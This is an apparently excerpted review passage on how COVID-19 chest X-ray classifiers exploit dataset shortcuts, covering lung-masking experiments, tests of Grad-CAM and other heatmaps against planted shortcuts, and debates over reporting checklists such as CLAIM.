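Maguolo and Nanni point out that their black square hid information about the source as well as the disease, so their results are a lower bound on how well a network can recognise a collection. They recommend that every study using Cohen's images include a baseline that identifies the source, so that readers can tell how much of the accuracy depends on the lungs.

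### Diagnosis without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni didn't train the same network on whole images, so their experiments don't show how much worse a COVID-19 classifier performs without the lungs. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, using the usual three classes of normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. They called it "ROI Hide-and-Seek" (ROI means region of interest) and proposed it as a routine check for new classifiers.

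They used version 5 of COVIDx, whose COVID-19 images came from different sources than the rest. A segmentation network outlined the lungs, and the team made four altered copies of the dataset. One kept only the area inside the outline, and another blacked it out. The other two did the same with rectangles drawn around the lungs. The team then trained five networks separately on each version. The table gives their accuracy, which is the average of the sensitivities for the three classes, so guessing would score about 33%.

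| Network | Whole image | Lungs only | Lungs removed | Rectangles only | Rectangles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDNet-CXR3-A | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-A | 91.3% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 86.3% |
| AlexNet | 91.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 91.0% | 81.7% |
| VGG-11 | 93.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 89.7% |

The networks' scores fell by at most 4.4 percentage points when the lungs were removed from the images. ResNet-50 recognised 93% of the COVID-19 images without lungs and 92% with them. Three of the five networks did better with only the background than with only the lungs. The test set had 100 COVID-19 images, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the background was clearly about as useful as the lungs. All five networks did slightly worse when they could see only the lungs, although Sadre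 and colleagues had expected them to improve.

Some features outside the lungs, such as tubes and wires, may have a real link to illness. A classifier that relied on them would partly be detecting how ill a patient was, but it wouldn't be recognising COVID-19.

The team also made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the ResNet-50 networks. The heatmaps typically highlighted the lungs when they were visible, and areas such as the stomach and arms when they weren't. Each heatmap came from a different network, and a network trained on images without visible lungs has to use other parts of the image. The difference therefore doesn't support Sadre and colleagues' suggestion that the highlighted regions may be arbitrary.

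The whole-image network's heatmaps matter more here, because a team that had trained only this network could have published heatmaps highlighting the lungs alongside an accuracy of 93.3%. Readers could not have told from those heatmaps that a network of the same design could reach 92.7% on the same X-rays with the lungs hidden.

### Keeping only the lungs

In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (*Medical Physics*), Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen tested whether removing the background from X-rays would stop models from relying on shortcuts there. They used two datasets. One came from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region and included infected and uninfected patients, each with an RT-PCR result from the day of the X-ray. The other was a later version of COVIDx, with negatives from the RSNA collection and positives from five other sources.

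They first trained networks on whole images and tested them with the sources swapped. One training set combined COVIDx positives with Valencia negatives, and its test set combined Valencia positives with COVIDx negatives. The networks found only 4% to 8% of the infected patients. VGG19 found 5%, or about 15 of 300. Only 10% of the images it flagged were positive, so it must also have flagged roughly 135 of the 300 uninfected patients. It was therefore about nine times as likely to flag an uninfected patient as an infected one, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise the source.

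In the opposite direction, the networks detected between 42% and 80% of infected patients. DenseNet201 reached 80% by flagging almost everyone, including nearly all of the uninfected patients.

Dhont and colleagues made heatmaps with XRAI, which divides an image into segments and ranks them by their influence on the output. The highest-ranked segments were rarely inside the lungs and often covered places where X-rays have letters or symbols. Someone looking at these heatmaps would probably conclude that the letters were the shortcut and that removing them would fix the problem.

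The team then blacked out everything outside the lungs, retrained four of the networks and tested them again. The table shows the results for networks trained on COVIDx. Each cell gives precision, the share of flagged images that were positive, followed by sensitivity.

| Network | COVIDx, whole image | COVIDx, lungs only | Valencia, whole image | Valencia, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98% / 85% | 97% / 80% | 56% / 44% | 61% / 43% |
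| ResNet50 | 98% / 77% | 97% / 87% | 61% / 48% | 63% / 64% |
| InceptionV3 | 98% / 84% | 98% / 80% | 60% / 55% | 61% / 51% |
| DenseNet201 | 96% / 87% | 95% / 86% | 58% / 55% | 63% / 71% |

The networks still did well on COVIDx and poorly on the Valencia images. Two of them found clearly more infected patients in Valencia than before, although the team's summary was that performance "does not change". Even these two had a precision of only 63%, compared with the 50% that flagging every image in the balanced test set would have given.

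Dhont and colleagues conclude that the bias came from differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, and not from letters or symbols. They had already resized all the images, normalised their brightness and evened out their contrast, so standard preparation hadn't removed these differences. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and didn't measure contrast or noise. Lung shape or disease severity could also have differed between the sources. The first networks may well have used the letters too, and the retrained ones may have switched to something inside the lungs that worked about as well.

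The networks trained on Valencia images detected only 59% to 71% of infected patients in Valencia, but they did about as well on COVIDx, so they don't seem to have depended much on the source of the images. Yet their heatmaps also mostly highlighted areas outside the lungs. Either the networks relied on something unrelated to the lungs that both datasets shared, or the XRAI heatmaps were wrong.

### Better images and a tighter crop

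Many images in the public collections were poor, which might have caused some of the trouble. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues looked for raw, high-quality X-rays instead of copies from PDF files. They collected 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from Spain, Germany and the United States, and 1,069 of patients who had other kinds of pneumonia before the pandemic. They avoided images of children and cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs, which removed most of the dates, letters and arrows in the corners.

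When they mixed all the sources, their best network had an AUC of 0.997. They found this suspiciously high because expert radiologists struggle to diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. They then trained networks on data with one source per class and tested them on held-out images from those sources and on images from new sources.

| COVID-19 source | Pneumonia source | AUC on the same sources | AUC on new sources |
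|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia (BIMCV-COVID-19+) | Valencia (PadChest) | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score comes from only 30 test images, but a score of 0.38 is worse than guessing and hard to explain if the network had learned to recognize the disease. The second network did better than guessing on images from new sources. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest it may have learned some real signs of COVID-19, though they think most of its performance came from confounders.

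They also tried to adapt a network to new sources by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish images and from 12% to 94% on CheXpert. They hoped the network had learned to ignore the source of an image, but each class again came from a single collection, so the network could have learned to recognise the two new sources instead. They used Grad-CAM to find out which had happened and called the results inconclusive.

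### Heatmaps in the shape of lungs

The heatmaps look far more reassuring when the classifier has seen only lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues trained three networks to classify X-rays as COVID-19, other lung opacity or normal in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021). They trained the networks on 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, once with whole images and once with everything outside the lungs blacked out.

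The researchers ran Grad-CAM on every test image and combined the results into one heatmap for each network and class, instead of printing a few examples. They did the same with LIME, a method that divides an image into patches and finds the ones that raise the probability of the predicted class.

The networks trained on whole images had higher F1-scores, but their heatmaps often highlighted the upper corners, where X-rays tend to have printed notes. For two networks, the heatmaps of the normal and lung opacity classes hardly touched the lungs. With the segmented images, the shape of the lungs was visible in every heatmap. Teixeira and colleagues concluded that segmentation makes a model more reliable, even though it lowers the score, because it forces the model to use only relevant information.

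The first half of this result is useful evidence because heat in the corners suggested a specific shortcut, and the COVID-19 score fell more than that of any other class without the corners. The team suspects that the networks had been relying on the words "AP Portable", which appear on X-rays from portable machines.

The lung-shaped heatmaps, however, are largely a result of the mask. Every segmented image is black outside the lungs, so a network has nothing there to respond to except the outline. Any network that uses the remaining pixels will tend to produce a lung-shaped heatmap, whether it detects pneumonia, the patient's age or the make of the scanner. Even with the mask, VGG16's heatmap for lung opacity also showed a lot of heat in the blacked-out areas.

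The team could have checked this with networks from a separate experiment, in which it had trained the same three designs to identify an image's source instead of the diagnosis. If those networks also produced lung-shaped heatmaps, the shape couldn't be a sign of medical knowledge. The team doesn't report making these heatmaps, but it does report F1-scores. The table gives the scores for recognising COVID-19 and for recognising images from Cohen's collection.

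| Network | COVID-19, whole image | COVID-19, lungs only | Cohen's collection, whole image | Cohen's collection, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Segmentation made the source harder to recognise but didn't hide it. The networks reached an F1-score of 0.61 to 0.65 from the lungs alone, while a program that always answered "Cohen" would score about 0.37.

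Teixeira and colleagues put more weight on the RSNA images, for which the score stayed at about 0.9. That is not far above the 0.84 that always answering "RSNA" would score, since RSNA supplied 386 of the 536 test images. Source is also hard to separate from disease here, as the team acknowledges, because most of Cohen's images showed COVID-19 and none of the RSNA images did. A network that truly recognised COVID-19 would therefore have named many sources correctly.

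In another test, which they considered their least biased, they trained networks on segmented COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and tested them on COVID-19 images from two other collections, then did the reverse. The best F1-scores were 0.77 and 0.70, and the AUC reached 0.9. They took this as confirmation that the networks were identifying COVID-19 and not the source of the images.

But RSNA images made up most of the negatives in both halves of the data. A program that recognised RSNA images and called everything else COVID-19 would have F1-scores of 0.84 on one half and 0.90 on the other, higher than any of the networks. The test therefore can't rule out that the networks relied on the source of the images. In the published version, Teixeira and colleagues concede that their results are "not entirely free of bias", because RSNA supplied the negatives and remained easy to identify.

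### How a shortcut gets inside the lungs

Letters and borders lie outside the lungs, but many other differences between collections, such as compression and the patient's age, also change how the lungs look. Exposure and contrast settings change the brightness of every pixel, and an AP view changes the apparent size of the heart, which alters the visible shape of the lungs.

Suppose four pixels in a patient's lung have brightnesses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Another hospital's software doubles the contrast, so the same pixels would be 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average distance from the mean brightness is 0.1 at the first hospital and 0.2 at the second. If all the COVID-19 images come from the second hospital, a network can separate the classes by checking whether this average is above 0.15, using only lung pixels and without detecting any sign of the disease.

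A heatmap of this network should be hot over the lungs, and it would be correct, because the network gets its information from the lungs. Blacking out the background wouldn't change its output at all.

Objects can also lie across the lungs. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) reports that about 30% of COVID-19 images show leads from heart monitors.

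Even data from one hospital can have a shortcut of this kind. Ben Ahmed and colleagues give the example of an X-ray machine that staff use only in a COVID-19 ward. If that machine leaves a recognisable signature in its images, a network could learn to detect the machine instead of the disease.

The strongest evidence that COVID-19 classifiers used signs of an image's source within the lungs comes from Dhont and colleagues, whose networks were given only the lungs and still did far better on COVIDx than on data from Valencia. This fits the earlier finding that positives and negatives in COVIDx differ in sharpness and contrast. Neither result identifies the exact feature that a network used. But a team that publishes a lung-centred heatmap is claiming that its model did not rely on the source of the images, and to support that claim it would need evidence that the lungs in its two classes look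 alike apart from the disease.

### What a black mask adds to an image

Masking part of an X-ray may change the output of a network trained on whole images because its training images had no large black shapes, even if the mask hid no information it needed. All the teams that blacked out regions in the experiments above avoided this problem by training new networks on masked images. They therefore tested what a network can learn from a dataset, not what an existing classifier does.

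Researchers can add a control mask when testing an existing system. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test of systems that answer questions about X-rays, using 452 cases in which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. The researchers blacked out that box and, separately, a box of the same size in a far corner or on the opposite side of the chest. If a system relies on the finding, its correct answers should change with the first mask and stay the same with the others. In 11 cases, however, the corner box overlapped the radiologist's box, so the control mask also hid part of the marked area.

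A black mask that follows the outline of the lungs still shows how large they are and how far the heart extends between them, which may reveal the patient's age or the view. Sadre and colleagues added their rectangles for this reason. Accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower with the rectangles removed than with only the lungs removed. The outline may explain part of this gap, but the rectangles also covered more of the chest, including wires and any lung tissue that the outline had missed. A rectangle still shows the size and position of the lungs, so even the lower scores don't come from the background alone.

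Errors in the lung outline can also differ between sources. The segmentation network that Sadre and colleagues used missed about 3% of the lung area in NIH images and 8% in images from Cohen's collection, which contained the COVID-19 patients. An image with its lungs "removed" could therefore still contain some lung, and more of it in Cohen's collection. Part of the difference may only reflect how people drew the reference outlines. Teixeira and colleagues found that the reference outlines for Cohen's images included the area where the lung and heart overlap, which their own network left out.

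*Mask of truth* (2024) uses a more gradual design to study other chest diseases and glaucoma. The researchers trained and tested networks on images without lungs and on images with only lungs, enlarging the masks step by step. As a mask grows, its edge follows the lungs less closely and any tissue left around them disappears. In one example, the largest masks cover the entire X-ray, leaving nothing for a classifier to use.

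## Tests of heatmaps against shortcuts planted on purpose

DeGrave's team and the Leeds group saw heatmaps highlight letters and wires, but they could not fully check the heatmaps because nobody knew everything the networks relied on. Other researchers have solved this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, confirm that the network depends on it, and then check whether the heatmaps highlight it.

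Most of these tests used photographs, or X-rays of conditions other than COVID-19, and several did not test Grad-CAM. The results depend heavily on whether the shortcut is a visible mark or something diffuse with no clear outline, such as blur or contrast, and on whether the reader already has reason to suspect it.

### A visible mark that the reader suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In each task they planted a signal in a single class, either a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% of these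 images switched to the class with the planted signal, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

They tested four methods that work pixel by pixel, but not Grad-CAM. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal, using a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

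| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network doesn't rely on it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. Across the three tasks, the similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, so someone who already suspected the tag and looked at images containing it would probably have seen it highlighted.

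In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested Grad-CAM, among other methods, on chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. They scored each heatmap by the share of the shortcut's pixels that fell within its hottest tenth, using only images where adding or removing the shortcut reversed the network's prediction.

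The two best methods were SHAP, which estimates how much groups of neighbouring pixels contribute to the output, and Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on its own heatmaps and was developed by members of the same team. Sun and colleagues concluded that the gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, performed poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the shortcut. SHAP was excellent on the tag but worked less well on the bright lines, which only Attri-Net highlighted in a form that people could interpret. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), reports that the planted words "CXR-ROOM1" were legible in the network's overall explanation of what an enlarged heart looks like.

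The scoring may have disadvantaged Grad-CAM. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the hottest tenth of the image is about five cells, while a line from top to bottom crosses at least seven. A Grad-CAM heatmap could therefore highlight the line and still miss much of it.

Grad-CAM did much better on a more lenient test. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained with a planted mark. The network was 98.0% accurate on marked images and 63.0% on clean ones. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the mark in 100% of marked images, compared with 96% for a plain saliency map. The test measured only the location of the peak, not how well the heat covered the mark.

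Grad-CAM also highlighted a likely shortcut in real COVID-19 images. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) trained a network on COVID-QU-Ex, a dataset of healthy, COVID-19 and pneumonia chest X-rays. They had already noticed text, markers and medical equipment in the corners of the images, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps in the paper mostly highlighted corners with text. The team had not planted this text and didn't test how removing it changed the network's output, so whether the network relied on it remains unknown. Still, the heatmaps were a useful warning, and they are evidence against the idea that Grad-CAM always makes a COVID-19 classifier look sound.

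### Heat on a mark that the network ignores

A method that highlights every mark would find a planted one, so heatmaps also need to be tested on networks that don't rely on the mark. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding the tag to images and making heatmaps for such networks. The heatmaps still resembled the ideal heatmap for a network that relied on the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 (middle column of the hand X-ray table). For input gradients, the similarity was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and only slightly lower, at 0.56, when it ignored the tag.

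Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied these false alarms with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class. In another, half of each class had it, so it didn't help. A third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer predicted the class.

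The team then gave all the networks the same test images, with and without the watermark, and made heatmaps with five methods, which did not include Grad-CAM. Watermarked areas received about twice the average importance, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 42% to 72% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. Watermarked areas received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

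Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly respond to conspicuous parts of an image. As a further check, they reversed the colour scale so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright. The images contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but some methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area in images without it.

These results apply to DeGrave's audit as well as to the favourable papers. A printed letter is bright and has sharp edges, so a heatmap could highlight it even if the model didn't use it. DeGrave's team had reason to trust their heatmaps because they swapped the markers and measured the change in the model's output. Grad-CAM doesn't work on individual pixels and may be less sensitive to edges, but Clark and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it is.

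### A visible mark that nobody suspects

A reader who doesn't know about a shortcut may look only at images that lack it. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from spurious and normal networks on images without the tag. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. A reader using guided backpropagation would therefore hardly have noticed a problem.

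The team concluded that none of the methods would reveal an unknown shortcut. This is less obvious for the three methods whose heatmaps had low similarity between the two kinds of network. But two normal networks might also produce different heatmaps, and the team's tables don't include that comparison. In practice, a reader has only one network and can't compare its heatmaps with those of a sound version.

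Grad-CAM has given conflicting results on images without the planted mark. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the heatmap's peak still fell on the mark's usual position in 92% of clean images, compared with 56% for plain saliency. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so the heatmap looked entirely reasonable although the network's reasoning was wrong. This second result comes from a single image. The textbook says such tools can reveal a shortcut "but only if you know to check", and even its more favourable result helps only a reader who wonders why an empty spot is highlighted.

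Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Both medians were the same whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts.

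The heatmaps therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only participants who had the warning and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as a tag, so it also requires the user to suspect that concept already. Radiologists reading chest X-rays might do better than these participants, but they might also overlook a printed letter in the corner because they are so used to seeing one.

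The reply *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that this verdict was too harsh. Its method also compares explanations of models that do and don't rely on a shortcut, but it measures how much information the explanations contain about that difference. The explanations often contained substantial information about a network's dependence on a shortcut, but in forms that people often couldn't perceive. This is a good reason to develop better tools for analysing heatmaps, but it offers little support for a paper whose readers judge a few printed heatmaps by eye.

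### Blur, brightness and contrast

Heatmaps did worst on diffuse shortcuts. In Adebayo and colleagues' three tasks, heatmaps for blur had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the ideal heatmap, even though the blur covered only the background, so the background was the correct region to highlight. These scores come from images that contained the blur, so knowing about it in advance didn't solve the problem. A contrast setting that changes the whole X-ray would be even harder for a heatmap to show, because no single region would be correct.

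Clark and colleagues planted a brightness shortcut by darkening half of their animal photographs and brightening half of their vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. The team then measured how much importance each of five methods assigned to an image's lightness rather than its hue and saturation. For four of the methods, this depended on how bright the test image was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use brightness.

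None of these experiments tested Grad-CAM on a planted diffuse shortcut, but it would probably fail there too, because it marks regions rather than the features in them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an experiment by Boland and colleagues in which noise spread across an image showed up in a network's early layers, and local marks such as a red square showed up in later ones. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, where information about noise or contrast may already have mixed with lung features.

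### Better heatmaps without better networks

If lung-centred heatmaps indicate a sound network, then networks with better heatmaps should also do better once the shortcut stops working. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They had initially assumed that the heatmaps could be trusted. One member of the team, Joseph Paul Cohen, later built the COVID-19 repository.

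Researchers planted a correlation between pneumonia and the X-ray view instead of a visible mark. In one experiment, 90% of the training X-rays with pneumonia came from one view, AP or PA, and the test set reversed the pattern. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20 on this test set, compared with 0.76 when the view and the disease were unrelated in the data. The researchers then tried several training methods that use radiologists' boxes around the pneumonia to discourage the network from relying on anything outside them.

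They scored the heatmaps by overlap, which is the area shared by the heat and the box divided by the total area the two cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. They used input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion (covering parts of the image in turn), but not Grad-CAM. The table gives selected results, and its overlap scores are for input gradients.

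| Training | View linked to disease in training | Test AUC | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the boxes | Yes | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff, which penalises changes in the network's features when the background is scrambled | Yes | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask's heatmaps were as good as those of the network trained without the shortcut, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff's predictions were by far the best of the three networks trained with the shortcut, but its heatmaps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. Someone choosing between GradMask and ActDiff by their heatmaps would have chosen the one with worse predictions.

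Viviano and colleagues now doubt that heatmaps can diagnose this kind of failure, but some of their results are more positive. The ordinary network's overlap fell when it learned the shortcut. In a second experiment, which linked an enlarged heart to the hospital, overlap fell from 0.48 to 0.40, and the average of 500 heatmaps showed more heat on the shoulder. GradMask and ActDiff also improved both the heatmaps and the predictions in that experiment. On simple drawings, where the shortcut was a small shape in a corner, better heatmaps reliably accompanied better predictions. Heatmaps seem more useful when a shortcut occupies a specific part of the image, which an X-ray view doesn't.

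Müller and colleagues faced the same difficulty with COVID-QU-Ex. They added a second network, called a lens, that learns to paint over small details that reveal the class. The Grad-CAM heat then moved from the corners to more relevant areas, including the lungs. They had no X-rays free of shortcuts to test on, so the heatmaps were their main evidence that the lens had worked.

The photographs with planted shortcuts did have clean test images. Training with a coloured dot that gave away the class reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.1% to 28.5%, and the lens brought it back up to 70.5%. A watermark across the whole picture reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 52.4%, and the lens raised it only to 61.0%. The lens could therefore have removed the corner text from the X-rays but left a more diffuse shortcut in place, and the heatmaps would still have shifted towards the lungs.

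*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes networks that depended heavily on the background even though their class activation maps were strongly concentrated. Grad-CAM belongs to this family of heatmaps.

According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on ten chest X-ray findings. The study, which others cite as Saporta and colleagues, compared the locations the heatmaps highlighted with those marked by radiologists. The Decoder reports that the heatmaps were less reliable than people had assumed. Even a heatmap that matched the radiologists' marks would not rule out a shortcut, because the network could be relying on one in the same location.

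### How much a good heatmap should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks that 20% of published COVID-19 classifiers are sound and the rest rely on shortcuts. Suppose a randomly chosen heatmap is centred on the lungs for 90% of sound classifiers and 70% of shortcut classifiers. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the published models.

Out of 1,000 classifiers, 200 are sound and 180 of those produce a lung-centred heatmap. Of the 800 that rely on shortcuts, 560 also produce one. The probability that a classifier with such a heatmap is sound is therefore

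$$\frac{180}{180+560}\approx 24\%$$

The heatmap raises the reader's estimate that the classifier is sound from 20% to 24%. Heat outside the lungs would change the estimate more, lowering it to about 8%, because 20 sound classifiers and 240 unsound ones would produce it.

Several heatmaps can be stronger evidence than one, but only if the team picks them at random and each adds new information. Suppose each sound classifier produces lung-centred heatmaps for 90% of its images and each shortcut classifier for 70%, and the images are independent. Four random heatmaps would all be lung-centred for about 66% of sound classifiers and 24% of shortcut classifiers. Seeing four such heatmaps would raise the estimated probability that a classifier is sound from 20% to 41%.

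This evidence disappears if the team makes 20 heatmaps and prints only the four best. A shortcut classifier would produce 14 lung-centred heatmaps on average, so it would almost certainly produce at least four. A sound classifier would too, so the reader's estimate stays at 20%.

Even randomly chosen heatmaps may provide less evidence than this calculation suggests, because a shortcut inside the lungs can repeatedly produce lung-centred heatmaps. One example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found that a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.85 when the positive images showed drains and 0.77 when they didn't. If such a shortcut classifier always produced lung-centred heatmaps, seeing a hundred of them would provide no more evidence that it was sound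 than seeing one.

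## Whether papers should be asked for heatmaps, and what they report now

Some of the researchers who exposed the faults in COVID-19 classifiers wanted teams to explain their models more, even though a few well-chosen heatmaps are weak evidence that a classifier is sound. Roberts and colleagues, who found none of the models they reviewed fit for clinical use, advised authors to demonstrate interpretability with methods such as heatmaps. DeGrave and colleagues called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Explainable AI covers methods, including Grad-CAM, that try to show how a model arrives at its output. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (*Lancet Digital Health*, 2021), argued against requiring it.

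### Arguments for and against a requirement

DeGrave and colleagues wanted researchers to examine how a model makes its predictions because some shortcuts also work on external test data. Their own audit supports this recommendation, since the external AUCs indicated a problem but not its cause.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics*, Giuste, Shi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 151 papers and concluded that a lack of transparency had greatly limited what AI achieved during the pandemic. They strongly supported wider use of explanation methods because doctors are reluctant to trust a system they can't understand.

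This account of the problem is doubtful for the imaging classifiers. Most of the deep-learning papers that Roberts and colleagues examined in detail had no external test, so a hospital had good reason to refuse those models however well their developers explained them. Giuste and colleagues themselves want a model to perform well on real-world data from outside its training set before anyone considers using it. But in one of their diagrams, a data scientist with a well-performing, explained model concludes that "the model interpretation validates the decision-making process". Okolo and colleagues drew the same conclusion from four heatmaps.

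Ghassemi and her co-authors argue that current explanation methods can't assure a doctor that a decision about an individual patient is right. A doctor looking at one patient's heatmap can't retrain the network or compare hundreds of other images. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommend rigorous internal and external testing as a more direct way to establish that a model is safe.

The review *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* similarly warns that explanations "are not evidence that a prediction is correct". It recommends testing whether explanations help doctors notice a system's errors and override it safely.

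Both sides want external tests, and much of their remaining disagreement comes from having different users in mind. Fuhrman, Gorre and colleagues (2021), in *A review of explainable and interpretable AI with applications in COVID‐19 imaging*, use "explainability" only for techniques that help developers understand and improve a system, and "interpretability" for a user's understanding of its output. DeGrave's audit is evidence that heatmaps can help developers, since they can look at many images, form a suspicion and test it. Ghassemi and her co-authors are mainly concerned with doctors, who can't do any of these things.

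Readers of a published paper are closer to the doctor's position, because they see only the heatmaps the team chose to print and usually can't run the network themselves. Requiring a heatmap in every paper would do little for them, since a team could comply by printing four that look good.

Relying on external tests alone was impractical in the spring of 2020. Few teams could get images from a second hospital, but any team with a trained network could make heatmaps in an afternoon. The COVIDNet-CT team found with an explanation method that their unfinished model was using the scanner table as a shortcut. Heatmaps are therefore worth making early in a project, but they don't replace a test on images from another hospital.

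Fuhrman and colleagues recommend using heatmaps cautiously, because their appearance and meaning depend on how they were made. They want developers to assess how useful heatmaps are for each task before clinical use, since a badly chosen one could confuse radiologists or slow them down. Readers can't tell from a picture in a paper whether a heatmap improves performance or is worth the extra reading time, which Fuhrman and colleagues consider the main questions for radiologists.

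They also describe a study of COVID-19 severity whose developers counted a heatmap as a success although it highlighted the heart instead of the lungs. The developers suggested that the network might be using the heart as a reference for judging how opaque the diseased areas were. Fuhrman and colleagues thought that, if so, removing the heart from the image beforehand might be a mistake. That explanation is possible, but the network might also have relied on a shortcut such as the X-ray view, which changes the heart's apparent size. The developers could have covered the heart and measured whether the severity scores got worse.

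### What the checklists require

CLAIM, the checklist that Roberts and colleagues used for their quality screen, has included explanation methods since its first edition in 2020. In *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024) made their own checklist by adding three items to CLAIM, all about running a model in a hospital. Their item 31 covers "methods for explainability or interpretability (e.g., saliency maps), and how they were validated". Under this item, an author who prints a heatmap should also report some check that the heatmap is right.

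*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presented an updated edition after two rounds of surveys completed by 72 panel members. The one-line version of item 31 is now "Methods for explainability or interpretability". The shorter line need not mean that the panel expects less, since the update discourages the word "validation" as ambiguous. The item's guidance begins "If applied", and authors can now mark any item as not applicable. Under CLAIM, authors should therefore describe a heatmap method if they used one, but they aren't required to use one.

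Several other items are more useful for detecting shortcuts. Authors should report a robustness or sensitivity analysis, a test on external data, and an analysis of the cases the model got wrong. A new item covers the image acquisition protocol, including the scanner manufacturer and settings, which could reveal that infected and uninfected patients were scanned on different machines.

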